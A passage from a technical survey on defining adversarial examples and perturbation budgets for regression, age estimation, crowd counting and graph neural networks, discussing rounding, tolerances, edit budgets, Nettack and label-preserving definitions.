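Rounding is a strict standard when counts are large. Campi and colleagues left one pattern, the chain of three edges, out of their attacks because the models' mean errors of 2.7 and 1.5 made it almost impossible to find graphs that met the first condition, a correct rounded prediction. Yet these errors were only about 0.35% and 0.21% of the true counts, which would be excellent accuracy for most purposes.

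Crowd counting has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The models estimate the number of people in a photograph by predicting a density map and summing its values. *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting* (Wu, Zou et al., 2021) attacked five such models, whose mean clean errors ranged from 62 to 110 people. Hardly any of their predictions would round to the exact count, so a definition that requires the clean prediction to be exactly right would be of little use.

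Wu and colleagues instead reported how far the mean absolute error rose. They placed a patch in each image and optimised it to push the predicted density map towards ten times the true one. A patch covering 0.07% of the image raised the error of the CSRNet model from 68 to 113, and one covering about 5% raised it to 464. The smallest patch raised the error of another model, CAN, from 62 to 303.

These errors are measured against the original count, but a patch pasted over a dense crowd may hide some people and lower the visible count. In an evenly spread crowd of 500, a patch over 5% of the image would hide about 25 people. This is small compared with CSRNet's increase of 395, so using the visible count as the true answer would not overturn the result.

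For a physical test, the researchers printed a patch and photographed it in a shopping mall. They used a different measure for this test, the change in the prediction as a percentage of the model's normal output. CAN's output changed by 983%, CSRNet's by 526% and DA-Net's by 252%. MCNN's changed by 100% and CMTL's by 77%, but their estimates were close to zero even though the attack was meant to inflate the count.

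This percentage can't exceed 100% for an undercount, because a count can't fall below zero, but it has no limit for an overcount. A model that misses an entire crowd therefore scores lower than one that triples the count, although missing the crowd may be more dangerous in a system meant to prevent a crush. Like the success rate in the EEG study, the percentage would also treat a corrected prediction as a successful attack. *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting* (2021) reports average errors and, separately, the percentage of overestimation for attacks that aim to increase the count.

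For large counts, a tolerance relative to the true number, such as 10%, would often make more sense than rounding. It would allow an error of 50 in a crowd of 500 and of 1.2 in a count of 12. But it becomes too strict near zero. For a count of 2, it allows an error of only 0.2, so a prediction that rounds correctly could still fail.

### Ages and legal limits

Ages are usually recorded as whole numbers, but few people would expect a model to tell someone's exact age from their face. For attacks on an age estimator, *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), which develops a method for detecting adversarial inputs, used an absolute tolerance of four years either side of the model's clean prediction. Like the shopping-mall percentage, this measures how far the prediction moves, not how far it is from the true value.

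The legal or contractual minimum age is a natural cut-off for age checks on websites. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested seven models with a minimum age of 13. They drew stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick onto photographs of younger children, none of which changes a child's true age. Their flip rate is the share of children whom a model correctly placed below 13 before the change and wrongly placed at 13 or above afterwards. This criterion has the same form as the first two conditions for counts, but uses one cut-off instead of a half-integer between each pair of adjacent answers.

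Drawn stubble flipped about 61% of correct decisions by MiVOLO, the most vulnerable model, on two of the three datasets. The average across all models and datasets was 21%, and the rate for LLaVA-1.6, the most resistant model, never exceeded 7.3%.

A flip rate counts only the decisions that get worse. On one dataset, a drawn moustache flipped 0.6% of MiVOLO's correct decisions, but the share of children MiVOLO classified correctly rose from 80.4% to 86.7%, because the moustache corrected many more decisions than it flipped. The flip rate shows whether a particular child could get past an age check, while the overall accuracy shows whether the manipulation would help children in general.

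Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, used an AI image editor to add beards, grey hair, make-up or wrinkles to photographs of people aged 10 to 21. Their "attack conversion rate" is the share of faces first predicted to be under 18 that the model predicts to be 18 or over after the edit. All four edits together converted 59% to 83% of these faces, depending on the model, and raised the predicted age by 7.7 years on average.

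Make-up alone converted 37% of faces on average, but the mean predicted age rose by only 0.05 years. Shen and colleagues conclude that make-up mainly pushes predictions near 18 over that threshold. This is partly right, since the faces with large upward jumps had an average clean prediction of 15.9. But those jumps averaged 5.9 years and made up 11% of the cases, so decreases elsewhere must have offset them in the mean.

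Some of these conversions may also have little to do with make-up. The rate covers only faces whose clean prediction is below 18, so random variation in the predictions can add conversions but never remove them. A control in which the editor redraws each face without adding make-up would show how much of the 37% comes from this effect.

Another weakness of the conversion rate is that it doesn't depend on the person's true age. Of the 329 people in the study, 161 were 18 or older. If a model estimates a 20-year-old's age as 17 and make-up raises the estimate to 19, this counts as a successful attack, even though the model's decision has gone from wrong to right. Sarridis and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only children below the cut-off.

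### Treating each value as a class

Another option is to treat every possible value as a separate category and use the ordinary definition for classifiers, but then all wrong answers count the same. Matak (2019), in *Angriffe gegen Neuronale Netzwerke*, a thesis on attacks against age classifiers, points out that predicting 66 for a 65-year-old lowers accuracy as much as predicting 6.

Matak therefore aimed for distant labels. The attack pushed predictions for people under 50 towards 90 and for everyone else towards 10, so the target was always at least 40 years from the true age. Matak calls this "semi-targeted" and suggests it for any task with ordered labels. On 100 test photographs, a one-step attack raised one classifier's mean absolute error from 9.5 to 47.8 years. Its predictions must have moved by at least 38 years on average, because an error can't grow by more than the prediction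 moves. More extreme targets of 0 and 100 worked less well, probably because they lay at the edge of the age range.

The definition for counts shares some of this weakness. If an attack moves a prediction from 12.1 to 12.6 or to 40 while the true count stays at 12, either result is one adversarial example. The margin doesn't distinguish them, because both errors are more than twice the clean error. A success rate based on rounding should therefore be reported with the size of the errors. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, do something similar for classifiers whose labels form a tree. They report both robustness and severity, which is the distance in meaning between the wrong label and the right one.

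Medical grades raise the same issue. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, has five grades in two widely used collections of retinal photographs. *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* (2021) attacks models that assign these grades and treats the grades as categories, so raising a healthy eye's predicted grade by one is as much of a success as raising it to the most severe grade. *A Survey on Ordinal Regression* (2025) notes that even without an attack, models often confuse neighbouring categories because the boundaries between them are blurred. An attack that shifts a borderline case by one grade may therefore add little to the model's ordinary error.

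### Using the order of the labels

Ordinal regression is the standard approach to predicting labels that have an order. *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka, 2020) describes it with a table of costs, where $c(y, r)$ is the cost of predicting $r$ when the truth is $y$. Treating each value as a separate class gives every wrong prediction a cost of 1. With absolute cost, $c(y, r) = |y - r|$, so for a true count of 12, predicting 13 has a cost of 1 and predicting 40 has a cost of 28. Ordinal methods generally use costs that never fall as the prediction moves further from the truth in either direction.

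Such a table could also be used to score attacks. An attacker would look for the change that causes the highest cost, measured against the new true label. The costs need not be symmetric, so a hospital could assign a much higher cost to missing a severe case than to sending a healthy patient for an unnecessary check. Someone still has to choose these costs, as with a tolerance, but they can reflect the consequences of each mistake more closely than a single cut-off can.

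Cao and colleagues also change how the model predicts one of $K$ ordered labels. The network answers $K - 1$ yes-or-no questions, where question $k$ is whether the label is above the $k$th-lowest rank. The predicted rank is one plus the number of yes answers. In an earlier design, the questions had separate weights and the answers could conflict, for instance by putting a person's age above 30 but not above 20. Cao and colleagues instead compute a single score $g(x)$ for all the questions and add a separate constant $b_k$ for each one. The answer to question $k$ is yes when $g(x) + b_k > 0$. They prove that the constants that minimise the training loss do not increase with $k$, so the answers are consistent.

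For an attacker, this is like rounding with uneven steps. The score crosses a boundary at each $-b_k$, and training sets the spacing between them. Suppose the boundaries between five grades lie at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 3. A score of 0.4 belongs to the third grade, and an increase of 0.2 moves it to the fourth. From 0.6, reaching the fifth grade takes an increase of more than 2.4. The score also has to pass through every grade on the way, which the earlier design did not guarantee.

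Cao and colleagues suggest also using their method for crowd counting. This would discard some information, because ordinal regression assumes that labels have an order but treats the distances between them as arbitrary. That suits disease grades, where the step from grade 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. But the difference between counts of 12 and 15 is exactly three, and absolute error uses this directly.

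The word "adversarial" can also mean something different in work on ordinal regression. In *Adversarial Surrogate Losses for Ordinal Regression*, Fathony, Bashiri and Ziebart (2017) train a predictor against an adversary that chooses worst-case approximations of the training labels and leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Certifying the rounded answer

Some certification methods, including the smoothing bounds for continuous outputs, give an interval that contains the model's output for every input in the perturbation set. Such an interval can also certify the rounded prediction. Rounded values change only at half-integers, such as 11.5 and 12.5, so if the interval contains none, every output in it rounds to the same whole number.

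For example, an interval from 11.7 to 12.4 guarantees that the rounded prediction is 12 on every allowed graph. An interval from 11.7 to 12.6 contains 12.5, so the certificate leaves both 12 and 13 possible. That doesn't prove an attack exists, because certified intervals are often wider than the range of outputs the model can produce.

If the certificate limits how far the output can move from the clean prediction, it guarantees the rounded answer only when that limit is smaller than the distance to the nearest half-integer. This distance is 0.4 for a clean prediction of 12.1 but only 0.05 for 12.45. Suppose that no single edge change can move a model's output by more than 0.15. Any two changes then move it by at most 0.3, so the rounded answer at 12.1 is safe against them, but at 12.45 the certificate can't rule out that a single change alters the answer. The certificate gives the prediction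 at 12.45 almost no protection, even though the margin in the attack definition makes that prediction harder to attack successfully.

The same reasoning works for other cut-offs. If the entire interval of predicted ages lies below 13, the model is guaranteed to keep a child out. With the ordinal method, the score's interval must contain none of the learned boundaries.

Not every certificate for a regression model supports this step. Wu and colleagues defend crowd counters by training them on randomly chosen pixels, 45 per image in their main experiment. Their theorem concerns the overlap between the largest values in the density maps for the clean and attacked images. The chance that the chosen pixels miss the adversarial patch entirely, which would leave the model's output unchanged, falls from 0.975 for the smallest patch to 0.183 for the largest. But the theorem doesn't limit how far the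 total count can move when the pixels include part of the patch, so it can't show that the count stays within any tolerance.

A valid interval can guarantee that the model's rounded answer stays the same, but whether that answer is right depends on the true count. If the rounded answer is right on the clean graph and no allowed change alters the count, it is right on every allowed graph. Suppose instead that the interval is 11.7 to 12.4, the clean count is 12, and one allowed change raises the count to 15. The interval then guarantees that the model's error is at most 0.4 on the clean graph and at least 2.6 on the changed one, so all three conditions for an adversarial example hold with $\delta = 1$, even though the rounded answer never changes.

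When the allowed graphs can have different true counts, a certificate has to check the graphs with each count separately. For graphs whose true count is $c$, every output must be at least $c - 0.5$ and less than $c + 0.5$. If the allowed graphs have counts of 12 and 15, a correct model's outputs round to 12 for some and 15 for others, so any single interval that covers them all contains 12.5, 13.5 and 14.5. A test that allows no rounding boundary inside that interval would therefore reject a model that is right on every allowed graph.

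## Limiting how many edges and nodes an attacker may change

Most graph studies define the perturbation set with a budget, a cap on the number of edges the attacker may change. This cap does not depend on the true answer, but it is popular for good reasons.

### Why researchers count edits

A program can easily check whether a graph is within a budget by comparing its adjacency matrix with the original and counting the entries that differ. This doesn't require running a model or knowing any labels, so the same budget sets the same test for every model, unlike the margin in the counting definition. Every graph within a budget of five is also within a budget of ten, so the worst possible damage never shrinks as the budget grows, and researchers can plot damage against budget.

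Limiting the number of edits also makes it practical to guarantee that an attack cannot change a prediction. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested models that predict the subjects of scientific papers in Citeseer, a citation network. They used a form of randomized smoothing that adds and deletes edges at random and takes the most common prediction. With one model trained on attacked graphs, about 71% of papers had a correct prediction that no three added edges could change, at a confidence level of 95%. For an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard type of GNN, the figure was 1.7%.

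A budget also roughly reflects an attacker's resources. Someone who adds false links to a social network has to create each one, and each one raises the risk of getting caught. Some edits are harder than others, since anyone can follow a celebrity but deleting a friendship between two strangers means breaking into an account. Even so, a cap on edits matches a real attacker's constraints more closely than a cap on, say, the change in the model's output.

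### Global and per-node budgets

Write $A$ for the clean adjacency matrix and $A'$ for the changed one, and let $\|\cdot\|_0$ be the number of non-zero entries. Each undirected edge occupies two entries, so a global budget of $\Delta$ requires

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|A - A'\|_0 \le \Delta.$$

Adding the diagonal 1–3 to the four-node ring changes two entries and uses one unit of the budget. The formula compares nodes by their numbers, whereas graph edit distance uses the best match between the nodes of the two graphs.

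A per-node (or local) budget limits the changes at each node $i$ separately:

$$\sum_j |A_{ij} - A'_{ij}| \le \Delta_i \quad \text{for every node } i.$$

The diagonal uses one unit of node 1's budget and one of node 3's.

The factor of one half is easy to omit. Gosch and colleagues report that a 5% budget allows 798 changes on Cora-ML, another citation network. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) lists 7,981 edges for Cora-ML, and 5% of that is 399. The larger figure seems to count every edge twice, once for each of its two entries in the adjacency matrix. Even 399 changes are about 70 times the average degree (number of edges per node) of 5.68.

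This matters most for nodes with few edges. If a paper has two citation links, an attacker can replace both by deleting them and adding two others. That takes four edits, or 0.05% of Cora-ML's edges, so a budget of 399 edits is enough to do this to about a hundred such papers. Gosch and colleagues report that most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges. When they attacked a GCN with global budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the nodes whose predictions changed had received more edits than they originally had edges.

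Studies that attack one target node at a time usually base the number of allowed changes on that node's degree. Zügner and colleagues allow the degree plus two. In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) allow as many changes as the degree, and the attacker can only add edges. Gosch and colleagues attack many nodes at once, and on most datasets they limit the changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down.

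| Edits at a node of degree | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to replace every neighbour | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Allowed by Zügner and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Allowed by Fang and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Allowed by Gosch and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Under the most generous of these rules, an attacker can replace all the neighbours of any node that has only one or two edges, as most nodes in Cora-ML do. Fang and colleagues describe their limit as a way to keep changes unnoticeable, yet it lets an attacker double the target's edges, so that half its neighbours are fake. Under the strictest rule, a node with one edge has a budget of zero, so the attacker cannot change its edges at all, although low-degree nodes tend to be the easiest to attack. Some of the robustness measured under this rule therefore comes from barring changes to the edges of one-edge nodes.

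Enforcing global and per-node limits together makes the search for an attack harder. Gosch and colleagues present the first method that enforces both while attacking many nodes at once. The method picks a random block of possible edge changes, gives each a weight between 0 and 1, and uses the model's gradient to raise the weights of the most damaging ones. It then goes through the changes from highest weight to lowest, accepting each in full only if the global budget and the budgets of both endpoints have room for it. After many rounds with fresh blocks, it turns the weights into definite changes.

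With a global budget of 25% and no per-node limit, attacks cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.5% to 38.0%. With both limits, accuracy fell to 48.5%. On Citeseer, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 38.0% with the global limit alone and to 45.3% with both. Adding the per-node limit reduced the accuracy loss by about a quarter on Cora-ML and a fifth on Citeseer.

The choice of budget also affects what a model learns from training on attacked graphs. On Karate Club, a small social network, a model trained against attacks with only a global limit learned to almost ignore the edges. This is sensible when an attacker can replace entire neighbourhoods, but it means the model benefits little from having a graph. When trained against attacks with both limits, the model kept using the edges. On Citeseer, each kind of training worked best against its own kind of attack. Against attacks with both limits,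 the model trained with both scored 70.1% and the model trained with only the global limit scored 68.5%. Against attacks with only a global limit, they scored 60.9% and 64.3% respectively.

### Nettack's tests for conspicuous changes

In 2018, Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, one of the first attacks on GNNs. They argued that only limiting the number of changes might not keep a graph looking realistic, particularly if the attack needed many, so they also required every change to pass two tests.

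One test concerns the degree distribution. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls roughly in proportion to $d^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law. The test checks whether a single value of $\alpha$ fits the clean and changed graphs together about as well as two separate values do. Let $D$ and $D'$ be the lists of degrees in the two graphs, leaving out nodes below a minimum degree, and let $l(\cdot)$ be the log-likelihood of a list under its best-fitting power law. The test statistic is

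$$\Lambda = 2\,l(D) + 2\,l(D') - 2\,l(D \cup D'),$$

where $D \cup D'$ is the two lists joined together. The attack may only use graphs with $\Lambda$ below about 0.004. This is very strict, since two independent samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. The reasoning was that a person checking for manipulation would rather investigate too often than miss a case.

The other test applies to yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in a paper's abstract. Removing a word always passes. For additions, the test links any two words that occur together in at least one paper, then calculates the chance of reaching the new word by starting from a random word in the target abstract and moving to a random linked word. The addition passes only if this chance exceeds a threshold, set at half the highest achievable value. Words that never appear alongside any of the abstract's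 own words always fail. A link from a very common word adds little to this chance, because that word has links to almost every other word.

Without this test, the words that Nettack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "david", which no paper in that class had used. With the test, they included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". These changes look much more natural, but they may also change the paper's true label, because a paper on neural networks that gains all three words might belong with the papers on probabilistic models, which are a separate class in this dataset.

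Nettack builds its attack one change at a time:

1. It trains a simplified GNN, without the usual non-linear steps, as a stand-in for the model under attack.
2. It lists every single edge or feature change that passes the tests.
3. For each one, it calculates how far the change would raise the best wrong class above the target's original class.
4. It makes the most damaging change and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

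Because the stand-in model is linear and has only two layers, step 3 needs a quick update rather than a full recalculation. The researchers then tested the attack on other models, mostly as poisoning, where the models are retrained on the changed graph, and found that it also worked as evasion.

Each of the five runs used 40 target nodes, all of which the stand-in model had classified correctly. The table gives the share of targets that a retrained GCN still classified correctly. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

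| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Random edges from the target to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, changing the target directly | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Nettack, changing only five of its neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The direct attack worked almost every time. Even among targets with more than 100 edges, only 5% kept a correct prediction, although the attacker was also allowed more than 100 changes for each of them. The two tests hardly weakened the attack on the stand-in model, so Nettack did not depend on changes the tests would have caught.

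### Rewiring a graph without changing any degree

The degree test cannot detect edge changes that leave every node's degree the same. For example, an attacker can replace two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b. Each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one, so no degree changes. The lists $D$ and $D'$ are then identical, and joining them doubles the count of every value. The best-fitting $\alpha$ stays the same, the joint log-likelihood is $2\,l(D)$, and $\Lambda = 4\,l(D) - 4\,l(D) = 0$, so the changed graph passes the test. By repeating such swaps, an attacker can turn a graph into any other graph in which every node has the same degree as before.

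Swapping one pair of edges can change a graph's triangle count without changing how many edges each node has. In a ring of six nodes numbered in order, replacing edges 3–4 and 6–1 with 1–3 and 4–6 produces two separate triangles, so the true count rises from 0 to 2. As described earlier, an ordinary message-passing network that starts all nodes from the same value gives both graphs the same output.

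How much this matters depends on the other limits. An attacker who controls only the target cannot complete a swap, because two of the four changes do not involve the target, but an attacker who controls both a and c can. Each swap also takes four edits, so a small global budget allows few of them. The gap is widest with large budgets, which Nettack's tests were supposed to cover. A per-node budget is more effective here because each swap takes two edits at every node involved. In the six-node ring, a limit of half the degree would allow only one edit per node and so forbid the swap.

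Another option is to let the attacker add an edge only between nodes that were already close, for example within two steps of each other. Friends of friends often become friends, so such an edge looks natural in a social network. But this limit would not stop the swap in the ring, since nodes 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and so are nodes 4 and 6.

For triangle counting, allowing new edges only between nearby nodes makes it harder to keep the true answer fixed. A new edge creates one triangle for each neighbour its endpoints share. Nodes exactly two steps apart always share a neighbour, so adding a single edge between them changes the true count, whereas a single edge between more distant nodes is more conspicuous but leaves the count unchanged.

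### What an attacker can do to nodes

Changes to nodes need their own limits, which depend on what the attacker has access to.

In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes, such as fake accounts, and connects them to existing ones. This assumes that the attacker can register accounts but cannot alter other people's links. On a site where users must accept friend requests, it also assumes that they accept. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of new nodes, the number of edges each one may have, and their features, which must stay within the range found in the original graph. The number of nodes alone is a poor measure of the attack's size, because three new nodes with ten edges each can add 30 edges.

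Injecting nodes leaves the original part of the graph unchanged, so every induced copy of a pattern survives, and an induced count can rise but not fall. A new node with a single edge cannot create a triangle or a 4-cycle.

Altering the features of existing nodes requires access to their records, for example through a hijacked account or a seller's own product page. Zügner and colleagues count feature changes and edge changes toward a single budget, so adding a word to an abstract counts as much as adding a citation. Limiting the number of changes is not enough when features are continuous, because a single entry could change by any amount. Chen and colleagues therefore also cap the change to each feature value in their definition of attacks that modify an existing graph.

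A more realistic attacker may be able to act only through accounts it already owns. Nettack specifies a set of attacker nodes and requires every changed edge to have at least one end in this set. The attack is direct if the set contains only the target, and Zügner and colleagues call it an influencer attack if the set excludes the target. With the same budget, the influencer attack was far weaker than the direct one, even though the attacker controlled five of the target's neighbours. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which nodes the attacker controls.

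### Keeping new neighbours similar

In many networks, connected nodes tend to be alike, a property called homophily. For instance, papers mostly cite papers on the same subject. Most GNNs rely on homophily, and a fake link between very different nodes may stand out.

Chen and colleagues found that injected nodes are especially likely to stand out. A modification attacker might add an edge between existing nodes $u$ and $v$. An injection attacker can instead place a new node between them, choose its features to have the same effect on the prediction for $u$, and then adjust those features to do more harm. For a simplified linear GNN with no defence, they proved that injection can do at least as much damage as modification, with no larger a budget. However, these adjustments never make the new node more similar to $u$ and can make it less similar. A defence that deletes edges between dissimilar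 nodes can then remove the injected edges while missing some of those added by modification, which makes injection the weaker attack.

To measure the effect, they define the homophily of a node $u$ as

$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big),$$

where $X_u$ is the node's feature vector, $d_u$ is its degree and sim is a similarity measure, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose a node and its two neighbours all have features (1, 0). Its homophily is 1. If the attacker attaches a node with features (0, 1), and all neighbours have equal weight, the sum points in the direction (2, 1) and homophily falls to $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$.

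An attack is "homophily unnoticeable" if it shifts the distribution of $h_u$ over all nodes by no more than a set amount. A hard cut-off would block every edge of an attack that ignored similarity, so Chen and colleagues instead reward similarity between injected nodes and their neighbours in the attack's objective. In tests on six benchmarks with 38 defended models, this version succeeded against defences that had stopped earlier injection attacks.

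*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) points out that the extra restriction weakens the attack against models with no defence. It proposes an attack that queries the target model directly and preserves homophily without an explicit penalty. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) uses a simpler method. Its attack may only connect a graph to nodes from other graphs in the dataset, which are real users, and does not change their features. None of the attacked test graphs had a homophily score below the lowest in the training graphs, so a filter that rejected unusually low scores would not have caught any of them.

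Similarity tests are useless for plain counting tasks. If every node has the same features, any two nodes are perfectly similar, so $h_u$ is 1 for every node with at least one edge and the test accepts every possible rewiring.

### Budgets and noise in recent work

Counting edges treats them all as equal, although some do far more damage than others. Fang and colleagues propose a measure of the "noise" that a new edge between a target $u$ and another node $v$ would bring:

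$$\mathrm{LN}(u,v) = \frac{\mathrm{DIS}(u,v)}{\sqrt{(|\mathcal{N}_u|+1)(|\mathcal{N}_v|+1)}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{N}_u|$ is the number of neighbours of $u$, counting $u$ itself, and DIS measures how much a stand-in GCN's class predictions differ between the two nodes. The denominator is there because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges when it averages over them. If two candidates are equally different from the target, one with a single neighbour adds about 1.8 times as much noise as one with eight.

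Their attacks use the measure to shorten the search. For each of 1,000 random target nodes, the strongest version looks for damaging combinations among the edges with the most noise. It changed the prediction to a wrong class for 96.8% of targets on a GCN trained on Cora, compared with 90.4% for an edges-only version of Nettack. On the much larger Pubmed network, the rates were 98.4% and 96.8%, and the average time per target fell from 30.9 seconds to 7.3. Nettack did better on some other models. The targets were random test nodes, so some of these successes may be mistakes the model already made on the clean graph.

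Despite its name, the noise measure reflects an edge's strength, not how noticeable the edge is. The two often go together, because the attacks mostly linked targets to low-degree nodes from other classes. This lowered the targets' homophily, so a similarity test would tend to flag the strongest edges first. The measure could serve as a budget if the total noise were capped instead of the number of edges. A very damaging edge would then use up more of the budget than a harmless one, but the perturbation set would depend on the stand-in model's predictions and would no longer be the same for everyone, which is the standard rule's main advantage.

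*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger budgets. Its benchmark covers ten networks whose nodes carry text, such as papers with abstracts or shop products with descriptions. It compares GNNs with large language models that read the text of a node and its neighbours. Attackers may change 20% of the edges at test time or 30% before training. On Cora, which has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, 20% is about 1,086 changes. Injection attacks on Cora have a comparable budget of 60 new nodes with 17 edges each, although the average node has four.

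The benchmark uses strong attacks because the models' ranking under weak ones mostly followed their accuracy on clean data. The effect of subtle changes to the text also depended on which text encoder the model used. An attack that swaps individual words for near-synonyms left a GCN with 57% accuracy on Cora when the GCN used the same encoder as the attack, but 85% and 87% with two other encoders.

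Lei and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the full text of 40% of the test nodes, or 80% of the training nodes. They told it to write text that did not belong to the node's original class, but still scored predictions against the original label. As with the seller's false floor area, this is reasonable if someone has falsified the database entry for a real paper. But if the node is only its text, as with a social media post, a model that classifies the new text correctly gets a worse score. In the test-time attacks on text, simple GNNs were robust, while the language models and several GNNs designed to resist edge attacks did badly. Part of that difference may arise because the benchmark favours models that rely less on a node's own text.

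The benchmark avoids one flaw of earlier studies because Lei and colleagues keep the test nodes out of training for test-time attacks. Gosch and colleagues showed that if the test nodes are in the training graph, a model can achieve perfect robustness by memorising the clean graph and ignoring later changes, without learning anything useful for new data.

### Injecting nodes into molecules

In the PEANUT study, Kohli and Sikdar extend node injection to graph-level regression, mainly for predicting molecular properties. Their attacker works at test time and does not know the model's parameters or training data. It does see the vector the model computes for each node just before the readout, but needs to see these vectors only once.

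The attack puts the vectors in a matrix $Z$, with one row per node, and finds the dominant eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$, which gives each node a weight for how strongly it follows the main pattern in $Z$. The attack then adds a few nodes with all-zero features and connects them to the existing nodes, with edge strengths proportional to these weights and negative values set to zero. For a simplified linear GNN, choosing edge strengths with an eigenvector moves the node vectors as far as the budget allows. The exact solution requires the model's parameters, so the attack uses $Z$ as an approximation.

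The budget here limits the sum of the squared edge strengths. If every strength is 0 or 1, this sum is the number of new edges. Fractional strengths allow many more edges, since a budget of 4 allows four edges of strength 1 or 16 edges of strength one half.

Kohli and Sikdar tested the attack on five molecular datasets. The table shows the prediction error after adding five nodes, either with the eigenvector method or with random edge strengths.

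| Dataset | Average nodes per graph | Error, clean | Error, eigenvector attack | Error, random injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSolv | 8.7 | 1.113 | 2.145 | 2.277 |
| ESOL | 13.3 | 0.422 | 0.858 | 0.767 |
| Lipophilicity | 27.0 | 0.629 | 0.861 | 0.786 |
| ZINC | 23.2 | 0.729 | 1.751 | 1.610 |
| AQSOL | 17.6 | 1.545 | 8.243 | 9.681 |

The errors grew on every dataset, but random injection did more damage than the eigenvector method on two of the five. This suggests that much of the harm comes from giving the model inputs unlike its training data, and less from choosing edges carefully. Adding a few nodes can also be a large change relative to the size of the graph, since five extra nodes enlarge an average FreeSolv molecule by 57%.

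The attack does not check whether the true target stayed the same. It searches for the largest change from the model's clean output, which can be large even when the model is right, as with the perfect linear model. For molecules, such a check would be hard to define. A node with no features, attached to every atom by a fraction of a bond, does not correspond to any real atom, so the changed graph has no true solubility. The results are good evidence that these models accept impossible inputs and respond badly to them, but not that their predictions for real molecules are wrong. Filtering the input may be enough to stop such attacks. In a test on classifying papers in Cora, deleting edges between dissimilar nodes reduced the loss of accuracy from about 46 percentage points to 0.4, but also lowered clean accuracy from 86.9% to 83.5%.

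The same attack makes more sense for traffic forecasting, where the nodes are road sensors and the edges already have fractional weights based on distance. Adding a fake sensor to the model's graph does not change the traffic on the road, so the true values stay the same. On a network of 228 sensors, the attack with the largest budget raised the mean absolute error of one-hour forecasts from 3.24 to 8.40, compared with 6.72 for random injection. On a network of 1,026 sensors, the eigenvector attack raised it from 3.49 to 5.78, while random injection raised it to 8.71.

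## Requiring that the true label stay the same

A budget limits the size of a change but not its effect on the true label. The obvious remedy is to allow only changes that preserve the label, and researchers studying attacks have had a formal version of this rule since 2018. Applying it requires a way to determine the true label of each changed graph, which nobody has labelled.

### The equivalence indicator

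Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, wrote the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\tilde G}\ \mathbb{1}[f(\tilde G, v) \neq y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{I}(G, \tilde G, v) = 1.$$

Here $v$ is the target node, $y$ is its label, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The equivalence indicator $\mathcal{I}$ is 1 when the clean graph $G$ and the changed graph $\tilde G$ mean the same thing for the task.

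Dai and colleagues define the indicator in two ways. If a gold-standard classifier $f^*$ is available, the graphs are equivalent exactly when $f^*$ gives them the same label. This worked for a synthetic task, counting a graph's connected components, because a program can find the exact answer by traversing the graph. Without a gold standard, the graphs count as equivalent if the attacker changed only a few edges, all between nodes that were already within a set number of steps of each other. In a friendship network, this rules out making many new friends at once or befriending someone with no friends in common.

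The fallback is not equivalent to the gold standard because it doesn't check labels. Even one edit between nearby nodes can change the true answer, as the diagonal did in the four-node ring. Newer attacks, including *EvA* (2025), still rely on small edits. *EvA* uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for damaging edge changes.

For real networks, where they had no gold standard, Dai and colleagues allowed the attacker to delete only one edge within two steps of the target. This cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 70.7%. Two edits would have cut it to 60% or lower, but they ruled out a second edit because most nodes have few edges and the true label might change. They argued that their attacks were probably valid, since the edits were tiny and did not change the node features. One of their examples casts some doubt on this, because the deleted edge had connected the target to a large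 community of its own class, and they called the GCN's new prediction reasonable.

### Adversarial and over-robust graphs

For images, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, put the truth into the definition by means of a reference classifier, such as human vision. Gosch and colleagues brought the idea to graphs in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Let $f$ be the model and $g$ the reference classifier, which stands in for the truth. A graph $\tilde G$ from the perturbation set is adversarial for $f$ at node $v$ when:

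1. $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$: the model is right on the clean graph.
2. $g(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v$: the change keeps the true label.
3. $f(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v$: the model's prediction changes.

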